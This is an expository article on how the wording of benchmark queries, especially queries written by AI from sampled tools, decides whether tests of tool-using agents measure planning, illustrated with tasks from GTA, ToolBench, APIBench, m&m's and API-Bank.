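# How the wording of benchmark queries shapes what tests of tool-using AI agents measure

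## What a tool-use test asks of an agent

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot look up a price or change a booking on its own. If a user asks a model without tools to arrange a meeting, it lists steps for the user to carry out by hand, as Granados (2026) describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. A tool-using agent is a language model connected to software that can take actions such as searching the web, reading the text in a photo, querying a database or sending an email.

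Researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them, to compare these agents. In a tool-use benchmark, each task gives the agent a request in ordinary language (the query) and a set of tools, and the researchers score what the agent does. The wording of the query affects how much the agent has to work out for itself. If the query specifies which tools to use, a good score is weaker evidence that the agent could have found them on its own.

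### Tools and the loop of calls

A model requests tools but never runs them. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, the model writes a structured request, other code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. That code may be the developer's application or, for tools such as web search, software on the model provider's servers.

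A model needs a description of each tool before it can call it, so the developer includes these descriptions in the model's input text. In the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, a description has a name, usually a plain-language explanation, and an input schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts, their types, and which ones are required. An output schema is optional. For example, an image-description tool takes an image and returns text, while a search tool takes search terms and returns results.

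Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, and it has spread quickly. Its July 2026 release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) report close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits. That month, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counted over 950 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools through the protocol, in Claude's directory.

Once the model has the query and the tool descriptions, the agent runs in a loop:

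1. The model writes a call. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, a call has an identifier, the name of the tool, and an input that fits the tool's schema.
2. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The identifier shows which call the result belongs to.
3. The model reads the conversation, now longer by one call and one result, and writes either another call or a final answer.

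A call can fail, for instance because a date is in the wrong format. Under MCP, the tool then returns an error message that the model can use to correct the call and try again.

### One task from start to finish

In one short task from *GTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of human-written queries, the agent receives a photo of a dish. The user wants to cook it and asks, "How many grams of pork mince do I need according to BBC Good Food?" The query doesn't name the dish or mention a tool.

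The agent needs two tools to solve this task. It first sends the photo to the image-description tool and learns that the dish is mapo tofu, a spicy tofu dish with minced pork. It then sends the search tool something like "mapo tofu BBC Good Food" and looks for the recipe in the results. BBC Good Food's *Mapo tofu* lists 450 grams of tofu, 100 grams of pork mince, 200 millilitres of stock and smaller amounts of other ingredients, for four people. The agent finds the amount of pork and answers 100, which Wang and colleagues recorded as the correct answer.

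A tool chain is a sequence of calls that solves a task, together with the arguments and results of each call. Benchmark authors often record one tool chain for each task, called the reference chain, to score agents against.

### The jobs inside a task

Even this small task requires an agent to do six things: decide whether it needs a tool, choose the tool, put the calls in order, fill in the arguments, read the results, and answer.

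An agent can fail at the start by answering from memory. Language models have seen many recipes, so a model might give a plausible quantity of pork without searching. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues told their query writers to tie search questions to a particular website or date, which also keeps the correct answer from changing. That is why the query mentions BBC Good Food. Their instructions to the models also included a reminder to consider whether the task calls for tools. Some benchmarks check for the opposite mistake, using a tool when none is needed. The synthetic benchmark in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) has 4,000 requests in ten families, one of which needs no tools.

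How hard it is to choose a tool depends a good deal on which tools are available. GTA has 14 tools, and several of them take an image and return text. One describes the whole picture, another reads any writing in it, and another reads mathematical formulas. Only the first is much use on a photo of a plate of food. Wang and colleagues print a sample prompt that lists just three tools, which makes the choice easier still. Tool lists outside benchmarks can be far longer. *GTM* (2025) reports that a single online marketplace offered over 39,000 MCP tools on December 1, 2025.

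The agent has to look at the photo before it searches, because the search depends on the name of the dish and the agent gets that name from the photo. The argument for the first call, the image file, is part of the task, but a good search string for the second combines words from the query with the name found in the first result.

An agent has to judge whether a tool's result is correct before using it. Another GTA task asks how many boxes of eggs a cook needs for twelve servings of a dish, and supplies photos of an egg box and a recipe. In the reference chain, the image-description tool returns a description of a box holding a dozen eggs, but a later call to a counting tool returns six. The recipe needs one egg per serving, so the right answer is two boxes, and an agent that relied on the first description would have answered one.

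Finally, the agent has to give an answer. The mapo tofu recipe serves four, so an agent could do everything else correctly and still go wrong by dividing the 100 grams into four portions of 25 grams.

Planning means working out which tools to use and in what order. It is separate from filling in arguments and formatting calls correctly, but an agent that plans perfectly will still fail if it writes a malformed call.

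### Step-by-step and end-to-end scoring

Wang and colleagues score agents in two modes. In step-by-step mode, the model receives the query and the first few steps of the reference chain and predicts the next step, without running any tools. For the pork-mince task, one test item would hold only the query and the photo, and the right prediction would be a call to the image-description tool. The next item would add that call and its result, and the right prediction would be a search. A model that had misidentified the dish in the first item would still get the correct name in the second, because the earlier steps always come from the reference chain.

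This lets Wang and colleagues score the jobs separately. They report the share of steps the model completes without errors, the accuracy of its tool choices, the accuracy of its arguments, and how well it sums up a final answer from a complete set of correct results.

In end-to-end mode, the agent does the whole task with live tools, and each step builds on the agent's own earlier steps. The main score measures whether the final answer is right. For questions with a single correct answer, the reply must contain certain words or numbers and must not contain certain others. Wang and colleagues also compare the set of tools the agent used with the set in the reference chain.

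Step-by-step and end-to-end scoring can give quite different impressions of the same agent. Suppose an agent gets each step right nine times out of ten, its errors are independent, and it never recovers from one. It scores 90% step by step but finishes only about 66% of four-step tasks (0.9⁴). End-to-end scoring is closer to what a user would experience, but a wrong answer doesn't show where the agent went wrong. Step-by-step scoring does show this, but it treats the reference chain as the only right way to proceed, so an agent that completes the task by another route loses marks.

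Some newer work scores both the calls and the outcome. *FlowScout* (2026) finds the longest series of matching calls that occurs in the same order in the agent's calls and the reference calls. Two calls match only if they use the same tool with identical arguments. *FlowScout* scores the final result separately.

### Measuring one ability and not another

People usually want to infer an ability from a benchmark score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as the model's capabilities. Whether that is justified depends on construct validity, a term from psychological testing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*, define it as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark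 is supposed to measure.

Bean and colleagues recommend that a benchmark measure only the ability it targets. This is difficult because nearly every task draws on several abilities. About a fifth of the benchmarks in their review require a particular output format that can be hard for a model to produce, so a low score may reflect only trouble with the format. They also advise measuring the parts of an ability separately when it has more than one.

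Ranking models by their final scores can give the wrong order for tool choice, as it does for two models in the GTA results. GPT-4o chose the right tool in 70% of steps, compared with 61% for an older version of GPT-4, but the older model got more of the final answers right, 47% against 42%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's weaker handling of tool arguments.

For agents, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter condition called task validity, which means that an agent should be able to solve a task if, and only if, it has the ability the task is meant to test. (The paper also asks for outcome validity, which means that the scoring should recognise success correctly.) One of its examples of a failure is τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some of the airline tasks in τ-bench are deliberately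 impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. An agent that does nothing and returns empty replies therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks without knowing anything about airline tickets, which is more than an agent built on GPT-4o passes.

Scoring that counts an empty reply as a success contains a shortcut, and a query can contain one too. Suppose the pork-mince query had told the agent to identify the dish with the image-description tool and then search Google for the BBC Good Food recipe. The photo, the tools and the correct answer would be the same. The agent would still have to write a sensible search string and find the right line in the recipe, but it would no longer have to decide which tools to use or in which order.

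### The argument about AI-generated queries

Wang and colleagues think that this is a common fault in tool-use benchmarks, and they trace it to the way researchers produce the queries. Writing thousands of queries by hand is slow, so many benchmark authors have had a language model write them. The argument against this practice can be put as four numbered premises, with the fourth as the conclusion:

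1. AI-generated queries often name the tools or the steps.
2. Naming the tools or steps removes planning from the task.
3. Real users seldom name the tools or steps.
4. So scores on AI-generated queries overstate what agents can do for users.

Wang and colleagues make each part of this argument, though they don't put it together in this form. They write that AI-generated queries often hint explicitly at the steps, and they give examples from earlier benchmarks, including ToolBench, a large collection of tasks written with ChatGPT. They want queries that leave the steps out in order to test reasoning and planning. They also say that AI-generated queries poorly reflect real situations.

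The fourth premise goes a little further than their own wording. They claim that existing tests fail to reveal how well agents solve real problems, which leaves open whether the scores are too high or too low. Concluding that the scores are too high also requires the second and third premises: the test spares the agent some work that real users would leave to it. How much too high they are depends on how much of a task's difficulty lies in the planning.

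They also object to single-step tasks, simulated tools and text-only tests. Any of these could distort a score, however the query is worded.

Wang and colleagues propose having people write the queries instead, though they acknowledge that each task then costs more than an AI-generated one. The writers start from a goal that someone might really have and leave the agent to find the tools and the steps. Two years later, in *GTA-2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) again list reliance on AI-generated queries among the reasons why tool-use benchmarks don't match real-world needs.

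## Queries that name the tools or the steps, and queries that name neither

A query can reveal which tools to use without revealing the order of the steps, and the reverse is also possible. Naming the tools and naming the steps are therefore better treated as separate faults, although the argument about AI-generated queries combines them. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by describing their own queries as tool-implicit and step-implicit, because the wording states neither the tools nor the steps.

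Sorting other people's queries takes somewhat more exact definitions:

- A query is tool-explicit if its wording matches the names or descriptions of the necessary tools, so that an agent can pick them from its list without working out how to solve the task.
- A query is tool-implicit if the agent has to infer the tools from the goal.
- A query is step-explicit if it lists the actions to take, in order.
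- A query is step-implicit if it states only the result that the user wants.

A query is tool-explicit if its meaning matches a tool, even if it shares no words with the tool's name. *LoSemB* (2025) notes that a user who wants to "check my account balance" and one who wants to "view my current funds" need the same tools. If the agent has a tool called "get_balance", both queries are tool-explicit, although only the first contains the word "balance".

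One of the GTA tasks can illustrate all four combinations. The user supplies a photo of a group of people and asks what percentage of them wear helmets. The recorded solution uses three tools. DetectGivenObject locates each person in the photo, RegionAttributeDescription describes a chosen feature of one part of an image (here, whether the person is wearing a helmet), and Calculator works out the percentage, which is 62.5%. The wording at the bottom right is GTA's own. The other three are variations on it with the same photo, tools and answer.

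| | Step-explicit | Step-implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-explicit | "Locate the people with DetectGivenObject, check each one for a helmet with RegionAttributeDescription, then get the percentage with Calculator." | "Use Calculator, DetectGivenObject and RegionAttributeDescription to tell me what percentage of people wear helmets." |
| Tool-implicit | "Find everyone in the photo, see who has a helmet on, then give me the percentage." | "What percentage of people wear helmets?" |

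In the top-right cell, the agent knows the tools but has to work out that it must locate the people before checking them. In the bottom-left cell, it knows the order of the steps but not the tools. To see who has a helmet on, it could describe each person in turn, run the detector again to look for helmets, or ask for a description of the whole photo. The two distinctions are therefore independent, but the bottom-left cell is the hardest to fill because developers tend to name tools after ordinary actions such as counting and searching, so a user who lists actions will often name a tool unintentionally.

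### Explicit and implicit calls

Many queries don't fit into one cell because they indicate some of the necessary calls but not others. Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, avoid this problem by applying the distinction to individual calls. They classify a call as implicit if the user's request doesn't directly specify it.

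Their main example is a pair of requests about a film. In the first, the user asks the agent to check the showtimes and then book a ticket for the first showing it finds, so the query states both calls. In the second, the user asks only for a ticket. The agent still has to check the showtimes, because the booking tool requires a time and the user hasn't given one. The need for this extra call comes from the tool's input schema, so a reader who saw only the query couldn't know about it.

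Implicit calls aren't all look-ups, though Crouse and colleagues had expected nearly all of them to be. The first call in their data is always implicit. To check what these calls did, they removed every conversation where the first call's name contained a word such as "search", "get" or "find", which left 43% of the conversations. The most common first calls in the remaining conversations computed a number. One user asks for the carbon footprint of a 150-watt refrigerator that runs all day on hydroelectric power. The agent first has to work out that the refrigerator uses 3.6 kilowatt-hours a day, a figure the user never mentions, and then pass it to the carbon-footprint tool. Another user wants some text at the bottom of a business card, and the agent has to create a blank card before it can add the text.

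### Four queries side by side

Wang and colleagues print one of their own queries next to one from each of three earlier benchmarks to show how theirs differ from AI-generated queries. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolBench; *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced APIBench, which tests whether a model can pick the right machine-learning model from an online library; and *m&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name whose tasks combine text, images and audio. The table below shows any words in each query that reveal the tools or the steps.

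| Benchmark and request | Words that point to a tool | Words that give steps or an order | What the agent still has to plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench: draw an equation and a phrase in ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters) | "ASCII art" (the name of the tool), "equation" (its matheq function), "text" (its figlet function) | "Also" adds a second drawing but sets no order | Whether to look up the available lettering styles first |
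| APIBench: help a zoo detect the movement of animals | "detect" (object detection), "TensorFlowHub" (the library) | "call API" (a single call) | Which model in the library to use |
| m&m's: illustrate a children's book and label the picture | "illustration" (image generation), "identify all the objects" (object detection), "add labels" (tagging) | "After we have the image", "then" | Almost nothing |
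| GTA: turn a table into a chart like the one in an example | "statistical chart" (Plot) | None | That it must read the table and describe the example before it plots anything |

The children's-book query fits the complaint best. Each request in it matches the description of one tool, though none gives a tool's exact name, and the linking words put the three calls in order. Almost the only choice left to the agent is between object detection and image segmentation, which also returns a list of objects.

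The ASCII-art query is a weaker example. Wang and colleagues list three functions as relevant to it, but one, which lists lettering styles, matches nothing the user asks for. The user wants two drawings and doesn't say how to make either. Qin and colleagues print a much more explicit query beside this one, in which the user asks the agent to retrieve the art styles for cows, then draw three breeds, and finally make the cow say "Moo!".

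Wang and colleagues present the ASCII-art query as AI-generated, but in the ToolBench paper it is one of the seed examples that the researchers gave ChatGPT to imitate. Qin and colleagues write that human experts wrote these examples. The query is therefore not evidence for the first premise, that AI-generated queries often name the tools or the steps. If anything, it is evidence that people write such queries too.

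The zoo query has a different fault. Wang and colleagues object that it takes only one step. The expected answer is one line of code that loads a particular object-detection model. With only one call, there is no order to plan, so the difference between step-explicit and step-implicit hardly matters. Patil and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to leave out the names of API calls and any hints about them. The query doesn't name a model, but it does narrow the choice to one of the benchmark's three libraries.

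By the same standard, GTA's own query isn't wholly tool-implicit. "Statistical chart" points to Plot, a tool for drawing diagrams and statistics, about as plainly as "add labels" points to tagging. The other two calls, reading the table and describing the example chart, are implicit. A longer version of the query, which served as a model for GTA's query writers, also specifies what goes on each axis. That helps the agent fill in the arguments for the plotting call, but not choose tools.

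One query per benchmark can't show how common each kind is, and exceptions are easy to find. In one m&m's query, the user has to give kindergarteners a quick presentation on why the sky is blue, and wants simple explanations and a suitable image. The three calls in the plan search Wikipedia, summarise the result and generate an image, but the user never mentions Wikipedia or asks for a search. In a human-written GTA query, the user asks the agent to convert a photo to cartoon style, generate a title and put it above the boy in font size 16, which looks a lot like a list of steps.

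### Counting the possible plans

A query that spells out the steps can leave an agent less to plan. In another GTA task, the user supplies a photo of three men who each want to buy a particular graphics card, and asks what they will spend in total at the price on the manufacturer's website. GPT-4 used three calls to count the men, find the price of $599, and multiply to get the correct answer of $1,797.

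If an agent can call any of GTA's 14 tools at each of three steps, there are 14 × 14 × 14 = 2,744 possible sequences. If the user names the three tools (the counter, the search engine and the calculator) but not their order, and the agent uses each once, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 sequences remain. If the user lists the steps in order, with the tool for each, only one remains. In general, a plan of *k* calls with *n* tools has *nᵏ* possible sequences. Naming *k* different tools, each used once, leaves *k*!, and listing the steps with their tools leaves one.

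A query that lists the actions but not the tools leaves the agent more to work out than one that names the tools, and less than one that names neither. If the query lists three actions and each could plausibly call for either of two tools, the agent must choose among 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible tool sequences.

These figures greatly overstate the size of the real search, because most of the 2,744 sequences make no sense. Some draw three charts in a row, and others turn the photo into a cartoon and then read the mathematical formulas in it. Many more are impossible because one tool can't accept the type of output the previous tool produces. Ma and colleagues built this restriction into m&m's.

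A competent agent would probably consider about a dozen plans for the graphics-card task. It could find the number of men with the counting tool, the object detector or the image-description tool. It has only one way to look up the price. It can do the multiplication with or without the calculator, and it can count the men before or after the search. That makes 3 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 12 plans. Naming the three tools in the query cuts the 12 plans to 2, because the calculation has to come last but the other two calls can come in either order. Listing the steps cuts them to 1.

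Naming the tools in a query removes most of the planning here but leaves the agent some of the ordering to work out. Naming only the actions can leave it some choice of tools. The premise that naming the tools or steps removes planning from the task is therefore roughly right but too simple. Finding out how far scores move when the wording changes would take experiments.

### Hard cases

Wang and colleagues told their query writers to avoid obvious references to a tool. One of the queries they rule out is "please describe the image for me", because it points to the ImageDescription tool. This may seem harsh. People asked each other to describe pictures long before anyone built a tool for it, and someone who types this sentence may have no idea that the agent has tools at all. The match is an accident of ordinary speech. (The same can't be said of another query they reject, "Please detect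 the orange", which few people would say unless they had seen the tool list.)

Still, the rule makes sense for a test of planning, because such a test depends on how much the agent has to work out, whatever the user had in mind. Renaming the tool would do little to make the query tool-implicit, since the agent also reads the tool's description, which mentions a description of the input image. Removing the tool would make the same query tool-implicit, because an agent that could only read text, detect objects and describe parts of an image would have to put a description together from several calls.

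The pork-mince query names a source, BBC Good Food, but no tool, so the agent has to infer that it should search the web. This is easy to infer because GoogleSearch is the only one of GTA's 14 tools that finds information on the web, which makes the call barely implicit. If the agent also had a web browser, it would have to choose between the two. If it had a tool for searching BBC Good Food's recipes, the same wording would make the call to that tool explicit. With any of these toolsets, the call that identifies the dish in the photo would remain implicit.

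A list of sub-goals is harder to classify. In the cartoon query, the user lists features of the finished picture, including a cartoon style and a title above the boy. Whether these amount to steps depends on how many tool calls each one takes. Converting the photo takes one call, so that sub-goal is a step. Putting the title above the boy takes two, because the agent has to find the boy before it can add the text, and the user doesn't mention finding him. In the children's-book query, each sub-goal takes one call, so the list of sub-goals is also the plan.

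Whether a request has implicit steps can also depend on the agent's tools. If the agent had a tool that could place a caption next to any object the user names, putting the title above the boy would become a single step. A booking tool that automatically chose the next showing would remove the implicit call from the film-ticket request.

Some goals can be served by only one of the available tools. Suppose someone asks whether to take an umbrella to work in Oslo this afternoon, and the agent's only tool returns weather forecasts. Nothing in the wording matches a forecast tool, so the query is tool-implicit, but the agent only has to decide whether to call the one tool it has. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tests this decision. Some of its queries are meant to be answered with a particular tool, such as a request for the current weather in a named city. Others ask for something the model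 can work out but the tool can't, such as an indefinite integral when the tool computes only definite ones.

In a benchmark with many tools, a short tool list in the prompt can have a similar effect to naming the tools in the query. The sample prompt from Wang and colleagues lists exactly the three tools in the reference chain for the task about boxes of eggs. An agent that sees only those three has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible sequences of three calls, instead of 2,744. If it also guesses that it needs each tool once, 6 remain, the same number as if the query had named the tools.

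How explicit a query is therefore depends on the tool set as well as the wording. Even if none of a benchmark's 200 queries mentions a tool, the list of tools shown to the agent can make it obvious which ones to use. To judge whether a query is tool-implicit, a reader needs to know which tools the agent could see, how their developers described them, and what arguments each one requires.

### Difficulty, vagueness and missing information

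An explicit query can still be difficult. Even when the user lists every call, the agent has to write the arguments, which Wang and colleagues found to be the weakest skill of most of the models they tested. A vague query has an unclear goal, as when someone is going to the zoo and "would like to track animals" (an example from Patil and colleagues). The helmet query, by contrast, has an exact goal but leaves out how to reach it. An underspecified query lacks a fact that the agent needs to finish the task, such as a date or a name. If neither the user's files nor the tools contain that fact, the agent can't find it, however well it plans.

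## How AI-generated queries come to spell out the steps

To create the children's-book query in m&m's, a program first picked image generation, object detection and tagging, and GPT-4 then wrote a request for an imagined user who would want all three in that order. Tools-first generation means choosing the tools first and then having a language model write a query that needs them. ToolBench and APIBench also work this way. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), another early benchmark, does too, except that people wrote its test queries.

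The first premise of the argument against AI-generated queries is that they name the tools or the steps. This recipe shows why they might, but how often they do is harder to establish.

### The recipe

Tools-first generation usually has five stages:

1. The researchers collect tools and their descriptions.
2. A program samples a few of the tools.
3. A language model reads the descriptions and writes a request that needs the sampled tools.
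4. A model or a program records a solution.
5. The researchers, or another model, filter out bad queries.

Starting from tools should at least produce queries that are relevant to them, whereas someone who starts from a goal may find that no tool in the collection serves it. Sampling can also cover every tool in a very large collection. And it's cheap. Li and colleagues spent about $8 on each conversation that people wrote and about 10 cents on each that language models wrote.

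### ToolBench as a worked case

Qin and colleagues collected tools first, explicitly rejecting the alternative of thinking up requests and then looking for tools. They began with 10,853 tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for software services, and kept the 3,451 that worked reliably. Those tools contain 16,464 functions, each of which an agent can call separately.

For single-tool queries, they went through the tools one at a time. For multi-tool queries, they chose two to five tools from the same category or themed collection on RapidAPI, with at most three functions from each tool. They had found that tools chosen at random from the whole marketplace often have too little in common to fit naturally into one request.

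ChatGPT then received the documentation for the sampled functions, instructions, and three examples to imitate. It had to write ten queries at a time and list the functions each one needed. Qin and colleagues discarded any query whose list included a function outside the sample, which left nearly 200,000. ChatGPT also searched for solutions, using a method that let it abandon a failed approach and try another. Qin and colleagues kept 126,486 solved queries to train their own model.

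The query-writing prompt, printed in an appendix to the paper, gives ChatGPT conflicting instructions. ChatGPT must state the user's needs without asking which function to use, and should try not to specify the functions. But every query must also require at least two functions, contain at least thirty words, and include a value for every required argument. If ChatGPT has no value, it should make one up, such as an exact street, a company name or a blue blanket.

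The prompt also contains a sample query that does list steps in order. It is for a climate-news tool with three functions, which return today's weather, past climate data and news about climate change. The user asks the agent first to get today's weather, then to check how often it rains in Ohio in September, and finally to find news about climate change. Each part of the request matches one function, so the query is both tool-explicit and step-explicit. Qin and colleagues present it as a model of how to use all of a tool's functions.

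The words "first", "then" and "finally" add little in this case, because none of the three calls depends on another's result and an agent could make them in any order. The query spells out the steps mainly because its requests match the functions one to one, so an agent can read it from left to right and make a call for each clause.

The seed examples also spell out steps. In three of the four that Qin and colleagues print for the ASCII-art tool, the user asks for a list of the available styles, which few people would want except as a step towards a drawing. One of these queries refers to "figlet styles", and the function is named "list figlet styles". Qin and colleagues told ChatGPT not to specify functions, but gave it several examples from human experts that came close to doing so.

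### Why the writer gives the plan away

Three features of the generation process tend to make queries explicit, even if nobody wants them to be. The most obvious is that the writer has just read the tool descriptions. A person who wants a banner made of typed characters is unlikely to know the word "figlet", but a writer with the documentation open will find it convenient to use.

The writer also has to justify every tool. Qin and colleagues tell ChatGPT that they won't accept a query that uses only one function. The safest way to meet this requirement is to mention each function's job in the query. If the writer leaves a call implicit, someone checking the query has to work out whether the task needs it, and the solver may manage without it.

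Requiring a query to supply every argument can make some of the tool calls unnecessary. Suppose a tools-first writer had to produce the pork-mince query from the image-description and search tools, with all the arguments filled in. The search needs the name of the dish, so the writer would put "mapo tofu" in the query, and the agent could search without using the photo. A good query has to include the facts that only the user knows, but leave out those that the agent can get from an earlier call. The ToolBench prompt doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of facts.

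Du, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *AnyTool*, built a benchmark of 400 queries by having GPT-4 explore the RapidAPI functions, call some of them and write queries from the results. In one query, the user asks for an image inspired by the current number-one song on the Billboard Hot 100, then gives the song's title and singer. GPT-4 put the result of the chart lookup into the query, so an agent can make the image without checking the chart.

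Filtering probably makes explicit queries even more common. If a model has to solve a query before it enters the collection, queries with steps that the model overlooks tend to drop out. A human check can have a similar effect. In m&m's, raters judged whether a recorded plan solved the query perfectly, which is easiest to confirm when the query and the plan list the same actions.

### Errands nobody would run

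A writer who has to fit several tools into one query also needs a reason for one person to want them all at once. The prompt for ToolBench's multi-tool queries includes an example with a basketball-news tool, a cat-facts tool and a hotel finder. The user wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe (presumably the basketball player Kobe Bryant) and hold a party for it, so they ask for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel near home in downtown Houston.

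People do look for hotels and read about basketball, but the combination is odd and exists only because the writer had three tools to fit in. The query is also easy to plan for, since each tool has its own phrase and the calls don't depend on each other.

Qin and colleagues tried to avoid this by sampling related tools, but even their seed examples have the problem. In one, the user is writing a research paper on exercise and wants cricket articles about the health benefits of sport, along with the chemical elements associated with exercising. In another, the user is planning a surprise birthday party and wants random words as themes, news about party trends, and details of local hotels, though none of the tools listed for that example can find a hotel.

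Some tools make it almost impossible to write a natural query. The sample tool list in the appendix contains a single tool, which generates fake data for testing software. Its functions return random values such as a longitude, a true-or-false value or a title like "Mr." A developer might want several of these, but ChatGPT had to write ten queries that each called for at least two of the functions, on subjects ranging from the user's friends and family to the user's company.

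Du and colleagues told GPT-4 to write queries that reflect real situations and that users could understand without knowing any tool names. They also told it to combine functions from two to five different categories, and some of the resulting queries are strange. For example, one user preparing a business presentation wants the top songs on Spotify, the win-loss records of American football teams, and some "hello world" placeholder text. GPT-4 also had to produce a solution to each query, so these tasks are solvable, but real users might still be unlikely to ask for them.

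The sampling also limits how long a solution can be. An APIBench query takes one call because the model that wrote it was given one function, and an m&m's query takes at most three tools because the program never sampled more. Wang and colleagues attribute the often overly brief or monotonous solutions of AI-generated queries to the limits of the model that writes them, but in these benchmarks the researchers largely set the length in advance. Sampling can also make solutions repetitive. The 882 queries in the final version of m&m's share 317 combinations of tools.

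### Who edited what

The amount of human work varied a good deal, as did the point at which people did it.

| Benchmark | Writer of the test queries | What the writer started from | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | ChatGPT | Functions from one tool or from two to five related tools | 48 seed examples |
| APIBench | GPT-4 | The documentation for one machine-learning model | 18 examples |
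| m&m's | GPT-4 | A chain of one to three tools, plus a real input such as a photo | Accepting or rejecting each query with its plan |
| API-Bank | Computer science students | Functions sampled from a pool of 73 | The queries, the calls, the replies and the checks |

APIBench had the least editing. Patil and colleagues wrote 18 examples, six for each of the three model libraries, and wrote or changed no other data by hand. They showed GPT-4 three of these examples at a time, and it wrote ten queries for each of 1,645 functions. Each query involved only one function, so GPT-4 never had to connect unrelated tools.

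For m&m's, Ma and colleagues built a network of 33 tools, linking two tools when one could accept the other's output. A program picked a path through the network and paired it with a real input from an existing dataset. GPT-4 wrote the query, and another program turned the path into a plan so that a language model couldn't invent an impossible solution. The links ensure that the tools fit together, which ToolBench's sampling doesn't guarantee, but the result may still be something nobody would want.

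Three people then rated all 4,427 pairs of queries and plans, and only 1,565 pairs (35%) satisfied all three raters. Ma and colleagues later cut these to 882 so that a few common tools wouldn't dominate. The queries were checked far more than ToolBench's were at the query-writing stage. But the raters judged whether the plan would work, not whether the query revealed it, so a query like the children's-book one would pass.

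API-Bank separates the effect of having a machine write the queries from the effect of choosing the tools first, because students wrote its queries. Li and colleagues sampled functions at random and asked the students to imagine a query that those functions could answer. For the harder tasks, the students saw between one and five functions and first decided whether the set could meet a complex need. ChatGPT could not reject a set of functions in this way when it wrote queries for ToolBench. Two students discussed each conversation and two others checked it, and the team discarded 21.5% of the 400 conversations written.

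The resulting query can be fairly implicit. In one example of the hardest kind of task, the user asks only for a financial analyst's monthly salary after taxes. The agent has to work out that it needs the salary before tax, find a tool that can look it up, and then find another that can deduct the tax. The query mentions salary and taxes, which helps with the search, but it doesn't give any steps.

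Language models wrote API-Bank's training data. When Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT all their requirements in a single prompt, only 5% of its output was usable, and GPT-4 reached only 25%. They therefore divided the work among five copies of ChatGPT. The first proposed subject areas, and the second invented functions. The third picked some functions and then wrote a query, so the queries still started from the tools. The fourth simulated the calls, and the fifth rejected 35% of the results. Human reviewers checked a sample of 100 conversations that passed and judged 94 usable.

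Before building the benchmark, Li and colleagues interviewed more than 500 people interested in giving tools to language models. Some were willing to split a complicated request into queries that each needed only one call, while others wanted to hand over the whole task at once. So some real users do part of the planning, which complicates the premise that users seldom name the tools or steps.

### A hand check of ToolBench

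Du and colleagues reviewed ToolBench's test queries by hand and removed those they considered unsolvable or otherwise unsuitable. They kept 632 of 1,100, or 57%. The share depends on how the queries combine tools:

| Tools behind the query | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 600 | 389 | 65% |
| Several tools from one category | 400 | 205 | 51% |
| Several tools from one collection | 100 | 38 | 38% |

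The multi-tool queries did worse, as one would expect if combining tools leads to contrived requests. But Du and colleagues don't say how many queries they removed for each reason, so the cause could instead be that longer requests contain more that can go wrong.

Three of the four grounds for removing a query are that it lacks essential information, contains fake values, or is too broad to score. Some queries, for instance, mention "my friend" without saying who that is. Fake values, such as web addresses that don't exist, are to be expected because the prompt told ChatGPT to make values up.

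Du and colleagues also removed ToolBench queries that specify a particular function, because they considered such requests unrealistic and because it is unclear how to score an agent that succeeds with a different function. ToolBench therefore contains some of these queries, even though its own prompt discouraged them. Without a count, we can't conclude that they are common.

A test by Qin and colleagues of how well search software could find the right functions from the query alone suggests that most queries don't name their functions exactly. A standard keyword search ranked a correct function first for about 18% of queries on average, compared with 78% for a model trained on ToolBench queries. If most queries repeated the names of their functions, the keyword search should have done better. But many of the 16,464 functions do similar jobs, so a query can closely match one function's description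 and still match several others. The test is therefore weak evidence of how many queries are tool-explicit in the looser sense of matching a tool's meaning.

In Qin and colleagues' main experiments, moreover, most agents didn't have to search, because they received the list of functions sampled for the query.

Faulty queries can lower an agent's score. Du and colleagues' own agent passed 45% of the original queries and 58% after the review, though an agent that combined GPT-4 with ToolBench's search model stayed at about 32%. ToolBench's scoring rule, by contrast, inflated scores. It counted a query as passed if a model judged that the tools the agent had found couldn't solve it, and Du and colleagues showed that an agent with randomly chosen tools could score 99%. Neither effect depends on whether the query names the steps.

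### The recipe or the machine

AI-generated queries may spell out the steps because of the recipe and the prompt, rather than because a model wrote them, and a person in the same position might do much the same. The ToolBench seed examples support this. Experts who could see the tool list wrote queries that ask for intermediate steps, and one that uses a function's name. Language models can also write implicit queries. For example, GPT-4 wrote the request in m&m's for a presentation on why the sky is blue.

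Crouse and colleagues provide the best evidence that the model matters too. They also start from tools, and have a language model write a sequence of calls and then a matching user request. But they choose some of the calls to keep implicit and instruct the model not to mention them. The model, OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-120B, often mentioned every call anyway. In one failed example, a user who wants to attach an insurance policy to a role called TeacherAccess tells the agent to retrieve the policy's details, determine its rank and then attach it, which is exactly the sequence of calls.

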